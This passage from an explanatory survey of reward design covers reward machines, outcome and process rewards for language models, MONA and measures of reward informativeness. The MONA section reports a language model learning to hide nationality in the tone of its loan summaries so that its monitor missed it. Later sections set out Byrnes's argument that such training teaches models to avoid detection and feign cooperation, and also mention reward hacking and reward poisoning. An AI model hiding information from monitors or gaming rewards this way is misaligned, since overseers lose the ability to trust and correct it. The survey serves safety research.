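They also had the model detect events from images and trained learners with the expert-written machines. Because the model sometimes misread an image, the learner kept a probability for each stage instead of tracking only one. This worked much better than using the model to judge progress on the whole task. In a task that involved putting a cube in a drawer, the learner succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for the best method without a machine.

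The detectors were the weak point. When a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both, it succeeded 53 percent of the time with the model's event detections and 97 percent with correct ones. A designer can specify the right stages in the right order and still get the wrong reward if the system cannot detect when a stage has ended.

### Machines learned from experience

A program can also infer the stages from the learner's attempts. The method of Parac and colleagues records which events the detectors detect in each attempt and whether the attempt succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. It then searches for a simple machine that fits these outcomes, giving less weight to uncertain detections. Whenever a new attempt doesn't fit the machine, the program searches for a better one, and the learner continues training with that. The results were comparable to those with handwritten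 machines, even though the detectors made errors.

The designer still chooses the events and provides the signal for success, but no longer has to know the order. Training can also remove an unnecessary order if the learner succeeds in a different way. But the program has no successful attempts to learn from until the learner sometimes succeeds, which brings back the sparse-reward problem. Varricchione and colleagues raise this as a drawback of learning reward machines from experience in complex worlds.

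In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to recover a reward machine from the states an agent passes through and information about its policy, with no record of rewards, events or stages. Their method can also request continuations of particular trajectories to narrow down the possible machines. However, behaviour is less informative about which parts of an order are necessary than about the order the agent follows. If an agent always collects the mail before the coffee, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether the person who set the task would have accepted the coffee first.

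## The view that how a task is done is part of what is wanted

Reward machines suit requirements that a detector can check, such as whether a robot has picked up the coffee, but designers often care about things that are harder to detect. A student who asks a tutoring program for help wants a sound explanation as well as the right answer. A bank that uses a program to review loan applications may want it to ignore applicants' nationality. Many researchers who work on language models and AI safety therefore think a reward should depend on the method as well as the result.

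People may want to reward how a task is done for two reasons. They may value the method for its own sake, in which case it is part of the goal and rewarding it does not break Sutton and Barto's rule. Or they may care only about the result but have no good way to measure it. For example, a user may give a high rating to an answer that misled them, and checking the method might reveal that the answer was misleading.

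### Computing outcome and process rewards

A language model usually solves a maths problem by writing a series of steps that ends in an answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on the answer. If the designer has the correct answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its language model R1, describes how a model can learn from such a reward. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution gets an advantage:

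(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in a correct solution more likely, including any mistakes that did not affect the answer. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

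A *process reward* depends on the steps. It usually comes from a second model, a *process reward model*, which has learned to judge them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes its output as

p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_(t−1)], x_t)

Here q is the problem, x_t is the step under review, and p_t is the estimated probability that this step is correct, given the steps before it. An *outcome reward model* instead takes the problem and the whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.

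The designer also has to decide how to combine the judgements on the steps. Adding them up can cause the same problem as the corridor's matching reward, which made walking back and forth earn more than reaching the goal. If each acceptable step earned 0.9, a five-step solution would earn 4.5, and padding it to 20 steps would raise the total to 18. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that language models trained with process rewards produced unnecessary steps, and sometimes nonsense. It reduced the problem by clipping the rewards and keeping the total within bounds.

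Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead multiplied the probabilities to get the chance that every step is correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each score 0.82, and twenty score 0.67, so this method slightly favours short solutions.

### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using primary-school maths problems and a 70-billion-parameter language model. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, then wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people.

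For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then chose one, either by majority vote on the answers or with the help of a reward model. To train the process reward model, they had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The table shows how often the chosen answer was wrong, and how often a correct answer came with at least one wrong step.

| What the model learned from | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with flawed reasoning (%) |
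|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers left more flawed reasoning behind correct ones. One problem was to work out how many face masks a man used in two days if he used six a day. The model correctly answered 12, but its explanation included "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because the human judges often disagreed. The 19.8 percent, for example, would be 7.9 percent if both judges had to find a mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

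The outcome reward model also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but only 77 percent of the time did they match the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used reinforcement learning to improve the model that had imitated people, the rate of flawed reasoning was almost the same with both kinds of reward model, at 3.4 percent with the outcome reward model and 3.8 percent with the process reward model.

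They warn that this may not hold outside maths, because bad steps in other tasks can help a model get a good result. For example, a manipulative remark can raise a user's rating, whereas a wrong step in maths usually leads to a wrong answer.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder competition problems and far more human judgements. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To test each reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems when given 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9 percent, the outcome reward model 63.8 percent and majority vote 61.3 percent.

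This comparison is imperfect because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human judges, and process supervision again did better. They think it helped because it shows where a solution went wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so a model learns little from finding out that another one is wrong.

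*Let's Verify Step by Step* also argues that process supervision is safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safety measures often make a system less capable, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. Here the safer method also performed better, so the paper calls the tax negative. But the experiments used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. Training a model on a process reward gives it an incentive to find steps that the reward model wrongly approves.

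### Why DeepSeek rewarded outcomes

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, with outcome rewards. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. It placed no other conditions on the reasoning, because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

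*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a model trained against a learned judge will find ways to exploit it, and retraining the judge takes more computing power and complicates the training. The researchers still think process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. They add that their failed attempts do not show that process rewards cannot work.

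R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek kept this reward even though it slightly reduced the model's performance, because people prefer reasoning they can read. The designers clearly valued how the model reasoned for its own sake, and not only as a means to better answers.

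The company's reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while its reward for harmlessness covered the reasoning as well. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result, the reward came from a model trained on people's preferences. The researchers used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking.

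### Who judges the steps

The difficulty of judging steps has remained a main concern of research on process rewards. One way to avoid human labelling is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and score the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75. *LeanPRM* (2026) credits this approach to Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, and lists several successors.

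Such a label estimates the value function, so it scores a step by its likely results. It can help a model learn which steps lead to success, but it doesn't encode a preference for honest or careful methods. If flattery made a high rating more likely, a flattering step would get a high score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models for agents, which act as well as reason, generally have to rely on eventual outcomes because it is often unclear whether a single action is correct.

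Other labels come from judging the step itself. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, used Gemini 3 Pro to label each step as valid or invalid, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those labels. Gemini was given the correct final answer, so even these labels were not independent of the outcome. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language. This avoids paying experts for labels or relying on another model's unreliable opinion, although the trained model can still make mistakes.

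*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that a model can learn to exploit any learned judge of steps, which brings back the problem that checkable answers had solved. It proposes instead that the model build programs from components whose permitted inputs and outputs are fixed in advance, so that ordinary code can check each step. Such checks are hard to exploit, but they cover only what the designer can define exactly. For example, code can check that a step produces a number more easily than that the number answers the user's question.

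*Rubric-based rewards* are meant for tasks with no single correct answer. The designer writes a list of criteria, and a grader, often another language model, gives points for each one the answer meets. A rubric for medical advice might give two points for naming the likely cause, one for admitting uncertainty and one for explaining when to see a doctor. The first criterion rewards the result, and the other two reward honesty and caution, so a rubric can combine outcome and process rewards. The weights matter as much as the criteria. With these weights, an answer that names the wrong cause but meets the other two criteria earns as much as one that only names the right cause.

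A rubric states what the designer wants, but the grader still has to judge whether an answer meets it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language models were reliable graders when they could compare a short answer with a correct one, but that this approach did not extend well to long pieces of writing. A model could also learn to add a sentence about uncertainty to every answer, whether or not it was uncertain.

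### Supervising the process for safety

The safety argument for process rewards concerns systems that may become good enough to deceive whoever measures their results. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, made an influential case for it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They describe a range from systems that people judge only by final results to systems made of steps that people understand and supervise directly. The James Webb Space Telescope is closer to the second kind, because engineers expected it to work based on their understanding of its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

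Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that supervising the process lets AI help with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades. Supervising the process also removes the incentive to manipulate the measure of success. A business adviser trained on profits could learn any strategy that raises the recorded profits, including a harmful one. Their process-based adviser instead imitates decisions that a human supervisor judges to be good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools.

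Supervising how a system does a long task depends on dividing the task into short steps that people can judge separately. For a literature review, the steps might be to clarify the question, search for studies, check each study for bias and combine those that pass. A designer who can write this list has already worked out much of the method, although Stuhlmüller and Byun hope the system will eventually divide up tasks itself.

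Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. They were concerned about *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later one so that the two together earn a high reward in an unwanted way. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this credit. In each state s, the learner picks the action a that maximises

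r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward from the task. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The learner ignores all later rewards, as if γ were 0, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

In the corridor, this would fix the matching reward. At γ = 0, the learner compares a reward of 1 for stepping right with 0 for stepping left, so it always goes right and reaches the goal.

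In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first had to summarise the application without the nationality, then accept or reject the applicant after reading only that summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A model could therefore get more reward by secretly passing on the nationality in its summary.

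With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to do this through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which meant the loan should be accepted, the summary presented these figures favourably. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English" and nothing else, the summary contained a warning that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged the summaries, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality.

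The MONA model had the same rewards, but its summary got no credit for the later decision. The model reached roughly the best accuracy possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor contributed little to this difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same.

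A further test showed why the approval must not depend on results. The approval for a summary depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision when given that summary. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries, even though it still optimised only one step at a time. By the same reasoning, step labels based on sampled continuations would not give MONA's protection.

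The experiment had only two steps, and the researchers designed it to make cheating worthwhile, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often such cheating occurs. MONA also cannot prevent a cheat that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the answers that a programming task's tests expect. The learner still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Learning not to get caught

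In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that judging visible steps is enough. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, as nearly all rewards in reinforcement learning do. Such a reward can penalise lying only when someone detects it. Byrnes argues that a capable learner will therefore learn to avoid getting caught, and may eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm.

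Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 for lying, loses 5 if the lie is caught, and gets 0 for honesty. If the overseer catches 40 percent of lies, the average reward for lying is 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, so honesty is better. If the learner finds a kind of lie that the overseer catches only 5 percent of the time, the average reward is 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, so lying is better despite the same penalty. A larger penalty would only mean that the learner had to find lies that are caught even less often.

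Process rewards for written reasoning are behaviorist in this sense, because writing is also an outward action. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent its internal reasoning. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a deception over several steps, but the overseer still bases its approval on what it can see.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes looks to human social instincts for an alternative. People can feel pride when they imagine a friend's approval, even if the friend will never find out what they did. Byrnes thinks the brain produces such rewards partly by reading its own internal activity, and suggests that an AI's reward could also depend on its internal activity. The reward would then depend less on catching bad behaviour from outside. But a program that reads internal activity can also make mistakes, and a learner trained on its output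 might learn to think in ways the program misreads.

Byrnes has not tested the argument experimentally. It mainly concerns a future system that learns much as the human brain does, although Byrnes expects it to apply to language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. It is less clear how far the argument applies to models that get much of their ability from imitating human text.

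In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes agrees that process supervision avoids training an AI to seek power through its actions in the world. But an AI may still develop long-term aims of its own. To predict whether an overseer will approve of a step, it has to think about the step's likely consequences, and it may come to care about some of them. As long as those aims help it win approval, training will reinforce them. If it later finds a plan that serves its aims against the overseer's interests, a bad rating may come too late to stop it.

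### Methods that the judges don't understand

The main objection to judging the method is that it can confine the learner to methods its judges already understand. Silver and Sutton raised this objection to rewards based on human "prejudgement", and DeepSeek had a similar reason for not constraining how R1-Zero reasoned. The standard example is "Move 37", played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer would have seen no reason to approve it.

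For example, suppose the door in cell 1 of the corridor is locked and a switch in cell 0 opens it, but the designer knows about neither. Pressing the switch, stepping right and going through the door takes three steps and earns 0.81 under the goal reward at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.66 for the long walk. An ordinary learner that discovers this route will keep using it. A MONA learner will not learn to press the switch, because pressing it brings no immediate reward and the designer has no reason to approve of it.

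Farquhar and colleagues think this loss may be acceptable. The ordinary learner would also keep using the switch if it instead disabled the sensor that detects the goal, which would let the learner collect the reward without reaching the goal. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good strategy. When the measure of success is imperfect, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people might not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking developers could probably still detect and correct.

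Designers can also loosen the limit. An overseer who can't devise a plan may still recognise that a step is useful, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. The overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on whether the step will lead to success. But bettors in the loan experiment might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, so the overseer would approve the cheat without understanding it.

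Another option is to let the learner look a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the learner was supposed to push one box into a hole. It could earn more by using one box to block a camera and then pushing both into the hole. Looking further ahead made this cheat more likely. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the learner had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, the learner still did the task without cheating when it looked ahead by some number of steps.

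Byrnes expects process supervision to be a severe handicap for advanced AI, though it may not handicap current systems at all and may even help them. A person trained this way would care only about whether their boss would approve of each email, and not about what happened after they sent it, whereas even a lazy employee cares a little about what happens next. Byrnes also thinks the boss would struggle to judge steps that depend on everything learned earlier in a project, unless each review took about as much work as the project itself.

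Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that competition will push developers towards training on outcomes, because training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve its score on that measure. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems, but systems trained as a whole outperformed them.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome rewards when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process rewards otherwise. A program that designs computer chips can learn from measurements of power use and area, while rewarding its method would require detailed expert knowledge of chip layout. But someone who relies on a program to answer a factual question may be unable to trust even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

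## How to measure how much of the solution a reward contains

The views described so far differ on where describing a task ends and programming its solution begins, partly because they use "how much of the solution" in different senses. Researchers have defined several quantities that could measure it, but these give different results even in the corridor.

### Control over the result

One possible measure is control, meaning how far the reward, rather than the environment, determines which policy is best. A designer can have complete control if episodes never end. For any policy that names one action for each state, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it. That policy then earns 1 on every step, and no other policy can earn more. Episodes in the corridor do end, which is why the matching reward made walking back and forth better than finishing.

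The remedy is to give a reward of 0 when the learner's action matches the chosen policy and −1 when it doesn't. The chosen policy then has a return of 0, the highest possible, and any policy that departs from it in a state the learner reaches has a lower return. This *mismatch penalty* makes the chosen policy best in any environment, whether or not episodes end. The limits that Abel and colleagues found apply to sets and rankings of policies, not to a single policy.

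*Policy teaching* is the problem of exercising this control with as small a change as possible to an existing reward. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to work by Zhang and Parkes in 2008, in which one party offers another incentives to change its policy. In the hostile version, *reward poisoning*, an attacker alters a reward to force a particular policy and keeps the change small to avoid detection.

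Banihashem and colleagues' designer is less demanding and only forbids certain actions in certain states. The designer looks for the new reward R that minimises

‖R̄ − R‖ − λρ

Here R̄ is the original reward, and ‖R̄ − R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to it. ρ is the learner's score under the original reward, and λ sets how much that score matters. Every policy that is best or nearly best under R must avoid the forbidden actions.

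The problem is easy if actions don't affect what happens next, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose a forbidden action earns 1 and two permitted ones earn 0.5 and 0.2. With λ at 0, the smallest change that works is to lower the 1 to 0.75 and raise the 0.5 to just above 0.75. Its size is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for lowering the forbidden action's reward alone.

In general, however, Banihashem and colleagues proved that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist. With 20 states and two permitted actions in each, there are about a million permitted policies, and the designer doesn't know which one has the lowest cost to bring about. Forcing one particular policy is much easier, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximate method for it. Dictating the whole solution can therefore take less computation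 than ruling out a few bad actions at the lowest cost.

The size of a change to the reward is a poor measure of how much the designer has prescribed. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 0.066 for each bump against the wall in cell 0. Bumping forever then earns 0.66, slightly more than the 0.656 for walking to the goal, so "always left" becomes the best policy. Replacing the goal reward with the step charge changes all ten rewards, by a total distance of about 3.6, but doesn't change the best policy.

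The best policy in the corridor doesn't show how much of the solution a reward contains either. The goal reward, the step charge and the mismatch charge all make "always right" the only best policy, although only the mismatch charge specifies it directly. If a door is added in cell 1, the best policy under the goal reward uses it, but the best policy under the mismatch charge is still "always right". A better test of control would compare the best policies across many environments. But somebody has to choose those environments, and a designer who doesn't know about the door may not include one.

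### Lookahead

Another candidate is lookahead, the number of future steps a learner must take into account to choose the right action. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* makes this precise. Let π be a best policy for the task. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following π, counting only the first reward and the h rewards after it. The *h-step optimality gap* of action a is

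δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

In cell 2 of the corridor, under the goal reward, the gap for stepping left is 0 when h is 0 or 1, because neither choice reaches the goal in time. When h is 2 or 3, only the learner that steps right reaches it, and the gap is 0.81. From h = 4 onwards both reach it, and the gap stays at 0.81 − 0.656, or about 0.154, which is the true loss from the mistake. In cell 0 the gap is 0 until h = 4. Under the step charge it is 0 until h = 5, because the two routes differ in total reward only once the better one has stopped incurring charges.

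A designer who knows V* can remove the need for lookahead by using V* as the potential, set to 0 at the goal. Each step then earns the task reward plus γV*(next cell) − V*(this cell). Stepping right from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and stepping left earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154.

| Cell | Reward for stepping right | Reward for stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.066 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.139 |
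| 2 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.190 |

Each reward is now the advantage of the action under the best policy, so a mistake immediately lowers the reward by the amount of long-run return it loses. Even reaching the goal earns 0, because the learner loses no return by going there. The thesis proves that with this potential the gap is the same for every h, because the best policy earns 0 on every step after the first action and counting more steps adds nothing. A learner that sees only the next reward can act perfectly, and the thesis calls its learning problem "trivial".

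The thesis also turns the gap into a score for any reward, called its *informativeness*. One version is

I(R) = −Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

where δ* is the full gap under the original task reward and δ_h is the gap under R. The sum runs over all states, all actions that are not best, and whichever values of h the designer cares about. A reward loses points wherever a short-sighted learner would underestimate the cost of a mistake, and the highest possible score is 0. With h = 0, the corridor's step charge scores −0.72, the goal reward −0.53, the rightward bonus −0.16 and the V* reward 0.

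The matching reward also scores 0 at h = 0, even though its best policy never reaches the goal. The thesis avoids this by considering only rewards that keep the original task's best policies best. Looking further ahead can also make a planner do worse under the matching reward. A planner that counts only the next reward goes straight to the goal, but one that counts the next three turns back at cell 4, because going left, right and right again earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, while finishing earns 1.

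How informative a reward is also depends on what the learner already does. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, revised the score to account for this. In the version they use in practice, they multiply two quantities for each action: how much better it really is than the learner's average choice in that state, and how much more immediate reward it gets. They then average these products, giving more weight to states that both the learner and the target policy visit often. Every reward scores 0 for a learner that already goes right in every cell, because it has nothing left to learn. Doubling all the rewards doubles the score, so scores are comparable only if the designer limits the size of the rewards.

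### Density without counting rewards

These scores assume that the learner can see which state it is in. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) studies tasks in which the learner sees only part of the state and has to remember the rest. It defines two kinds of density, neither of which depends on how often the learner gets a reward.

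Both definitions use reward machines whose events depend only on what the learner can observe. A machine *encodes* a task if every policy has the same expected return under the machine as under the real reward. A machine is *perfect* if its current stage and the current observation and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would.

- A reward is *structurally dense* if at least one machine encodes the task and every machine that does so is perfect. Nobody can then reproduce the reward without keeping track of everything the learner needs to remember.
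- A reward is *potentially dense* if no potential can improve the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward and breaks ties at random. If some potential would lead a greedy learner to a higher return in the original task, the reward is *potentially sparse*.

Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that if a reward is dense in both senses, the greedy policy is already the best policy, so the learner needs no lookahead. In their proof, a perfect machine supplies the missing memory, so the learner knows the state. Using V* as the potential then makes the greedy policy best. If no potential can improve on the greedy policy for the unshaped reward, that policy must be best too.

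The corridor's goal reward is sparse in the usual sense, but it is structurally dense because the learner can see its cell and has nothing to remember. It is still potentially sparse. Both actions earn 0 in cells 0 to 3, so a greedy learner chooses between them with equal probability, and its expected return is about 0.25 instead of 0.66. The rightward bonus is both structurally and potentially dense.

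The matching reward counts as potentially sparse, although it gives an instruction in every cell. A greedy learner that follows these instructions earns 4.10, but with a suitable potential it would walk back and forth and earn 6.55. Because the definition measures return using the reward itself, it can detect when the immediate rewards and the total favour different policies, but not when both favour policies the designer didn't want.

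An experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues shows why they do not use the frequency of rewards as the measure. A learner had to follow an invisible path to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sent it back to the start, so it had to remember which tiles were safe. With a reward only for success, five kinds of neural network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes. When the researchers added a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, success rose to between 26 and 75 percent. They also tried a tiny reward for re-entering familiar tiles, designed to be as frequent as the progress reward but too small to change the best policy. With that reward, success fell to between 2 and 7 percent.

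The theorem applies to planning and doesn't predict learning speed. In another of their tasks, the learner had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. One version rewarded each correct symbol, and the other gave the same total reward at the end. By their analysis, the two versions differ in potential density. Yet the networks that could learn one version did about equally well on the other, and bonuses for exploring made almost no difference in either. The learner saw the symbols whatever it did, so it had nothing to explore.

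### Exploration

A reward can also contain part of the solution by making the right behaviour easier to stumble upon. Many learners explore by *ε-greedy* choice: they usually take the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε they pick an action at random. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, measure how well this works with the *myopic exploration gap*. For tasks small enough to list every state, the gap α is the largest value, over all alternative policies π′, of

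(return of π′ − return of the current policy) / √c

Here c measures how far π′ is from what the learner already tries. It is the smallest number, at least 1, such that at every step, neither π′ nor the current policy takes any action in any state more than c times as often as the exploring learner does. A large gap means a clearly better policy is nearby. Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes the learner may need before it abandons a bad policy grows in proportion to 1/α².

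Episodes have a fixed length and no discounting, so suppose an episode in the corridor lasts five steps. The learner currently prefers left everywhere, and ε is 0.1, so it steps right 5 percent of the time. Under the goal reward, the learner earns something only if it steps right all five times. It does this in 0.05⁵ of its episodes, or one in 3.2 million, so α is about 0.00056 and 1/α² is 3.2 million.

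If the goal reward is replaced with a *breadcrumb reward* of 0.2 for each new cell the learner reaches, a policy that steps right just once is already better by 0.2, and the exploring learner often comes close to that policy. Here c is about 22, and 1/α² falls to about 550. For the mismatch charge, rescaled to the same range, it is about 60, because every step right counts, even if the learner later retraces it.

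Small intermediate rewards help only if they lead towards the goal. Dann and colleagues describe a grid in which the learner needs 13 steps to reach the goal. Small rewards along the shortest path make the gap much larger, but equally small rewards along a path to the opposite corner draw the learner there. Once its policy collects them all, the gap is as small as if only the goal had a reward.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the gap in tasks of this kind. The rewards affect the gap only through the returns of whole policies, and shaping shifts all those returns by the same amount. The V* reward therefore has the same gap as the goal reward, corresponding to 3.2 million episodes, even though a learner that looks one step ahead can follow the V* reward perfectly.

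Dann and colleagues resolve this apparent contradiction with the learner's starting estimates, which their measure leaves out. Suppose the estimates start at 0 in the corridor with the V* reward, and the learner breaks ties by going left. Trying a wrong move lowers the estimate for that move, as it does under the step charge, so the learner makes one mistake in each cell and reaches the goal on step 14.

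If the estimates start at −1 instead, they are lower than anything the learner will experience. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate repeats its first choice, as it did with the potential of −10, and never leaves cell 0. Only a lucky run of random moves could get it out, as under the goal reward.

So the V* reward marks the best action in every cell, but the learner has to try the alternatives before it can compare them, and it does so because its estimates start at 0. Dann and colleagues prove the same contrast for a tree of two-way choices with one goal. With a suitable potential and estimates starting at 0, the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of choices, but it grows exponentially when the estimates start at −1.

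Other learners explore by *optimism*, assuming that anything they have not tried enough is as good as the evidence allows. For these learners, in tasks that never end, Dai and Walter (2019) define the *maximum expected hitting cost* in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process and Informativeness*. The cost of a step is the amount by which its reward falls short of the maximum. They find the lowest expected total cost of getting from each state to each other state, and their measure is the largest of these values. Their upper limit on the reward lost during learning grows in proportion to this measure.

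Shaping can change this measure, but in a large class of tasks by at most a factor of two. If a potential lowers the cost of going from one state to another, it raises the cost of returning by the same amount. The total cost of the round trip stays the same, so the higher of the two costs can fall by at most half. In Dai and Walter's two-state example, the costs of the two directions are 2.2 and 2.0, and a potential can make both 2.1.

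In the corridor, this measure allows no shaping. Suppose the learner returns to cell 0 whenever it reaches the goal. The highest-cost trip is then from cell 0 to cell 4, with four unrewarded steps and a cost of 4. Dai and Walter require every reward to stay between 0 and the known maximum. Steps to the left earn 0, so any potential that rises towards the goal would push their rewards below 0.

### What the designer had to know

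None of these quantities depends on how the designer came up with the reward. A different test is whether someone could have written the reward without already knowing a solution. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes both extremes. For a reward given only on success, the designer just has to say what counts as completing the task. At the other extreme, an expert already has the best policy and its value function, and uses them to design rewards for a learner.

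In the corridor, the goal reward and the step charge pass this test. To write the midpoint bonus, the designer must know one cell on the route. The rightward bonus requires knowing the direction of the goal, and the V* reward requires knowing the value of every cell.

The expert in the thesis does a lot of computation to design a reward. People find a V* reward hard to read because it gives different numbers in nearly every state, so the thesis looks for informative rewards that are zero in most states. One test world is a grid of 49 cells in four rooms, where the expert may put rewards in five cells besides the goal. The method first solves the grid, then chooses the five cells one at a time by comparing all the remaining candidates. This takes about 230 optimisation problems with 196 unknowns each. A robot doesn't need this much computation to cross a small grid, but the method is also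 meant for human learners, such as players of educational games and trainees in simulators, and a teacher who knows the solution still has to convey it to them.

The test also has weaknesses. It depends on how a reward was made, which nobody can tell from the reward's values. In another method in the thesis, the learner builds its own extra rewards during training, without an expert. If these matched the V* reward, they would contain the whole solution even though the designer had never known it.

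Some goals are also impossible to reward without knowing something about the solution. Suppose a designer wants to give a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 in the fewest possible steps and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't specify a route, but to calculate it, the designer must know that the shortest route takes five steps. The step penalty avoids the problem because it makes shorter routes score higher without requiring the designer to know the length of the shortest one.

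### Separate scales

Each measure ranks the four rewards below in a different order. The second column assumes cell 1 has the door the designer didn't know about, and the other columns describe the corridor without it.

| Reward | Does the best policy use the door? | Rewards a planner must count in cell 0 | Exploration difficulty (1/α²) | What the designer had to know |
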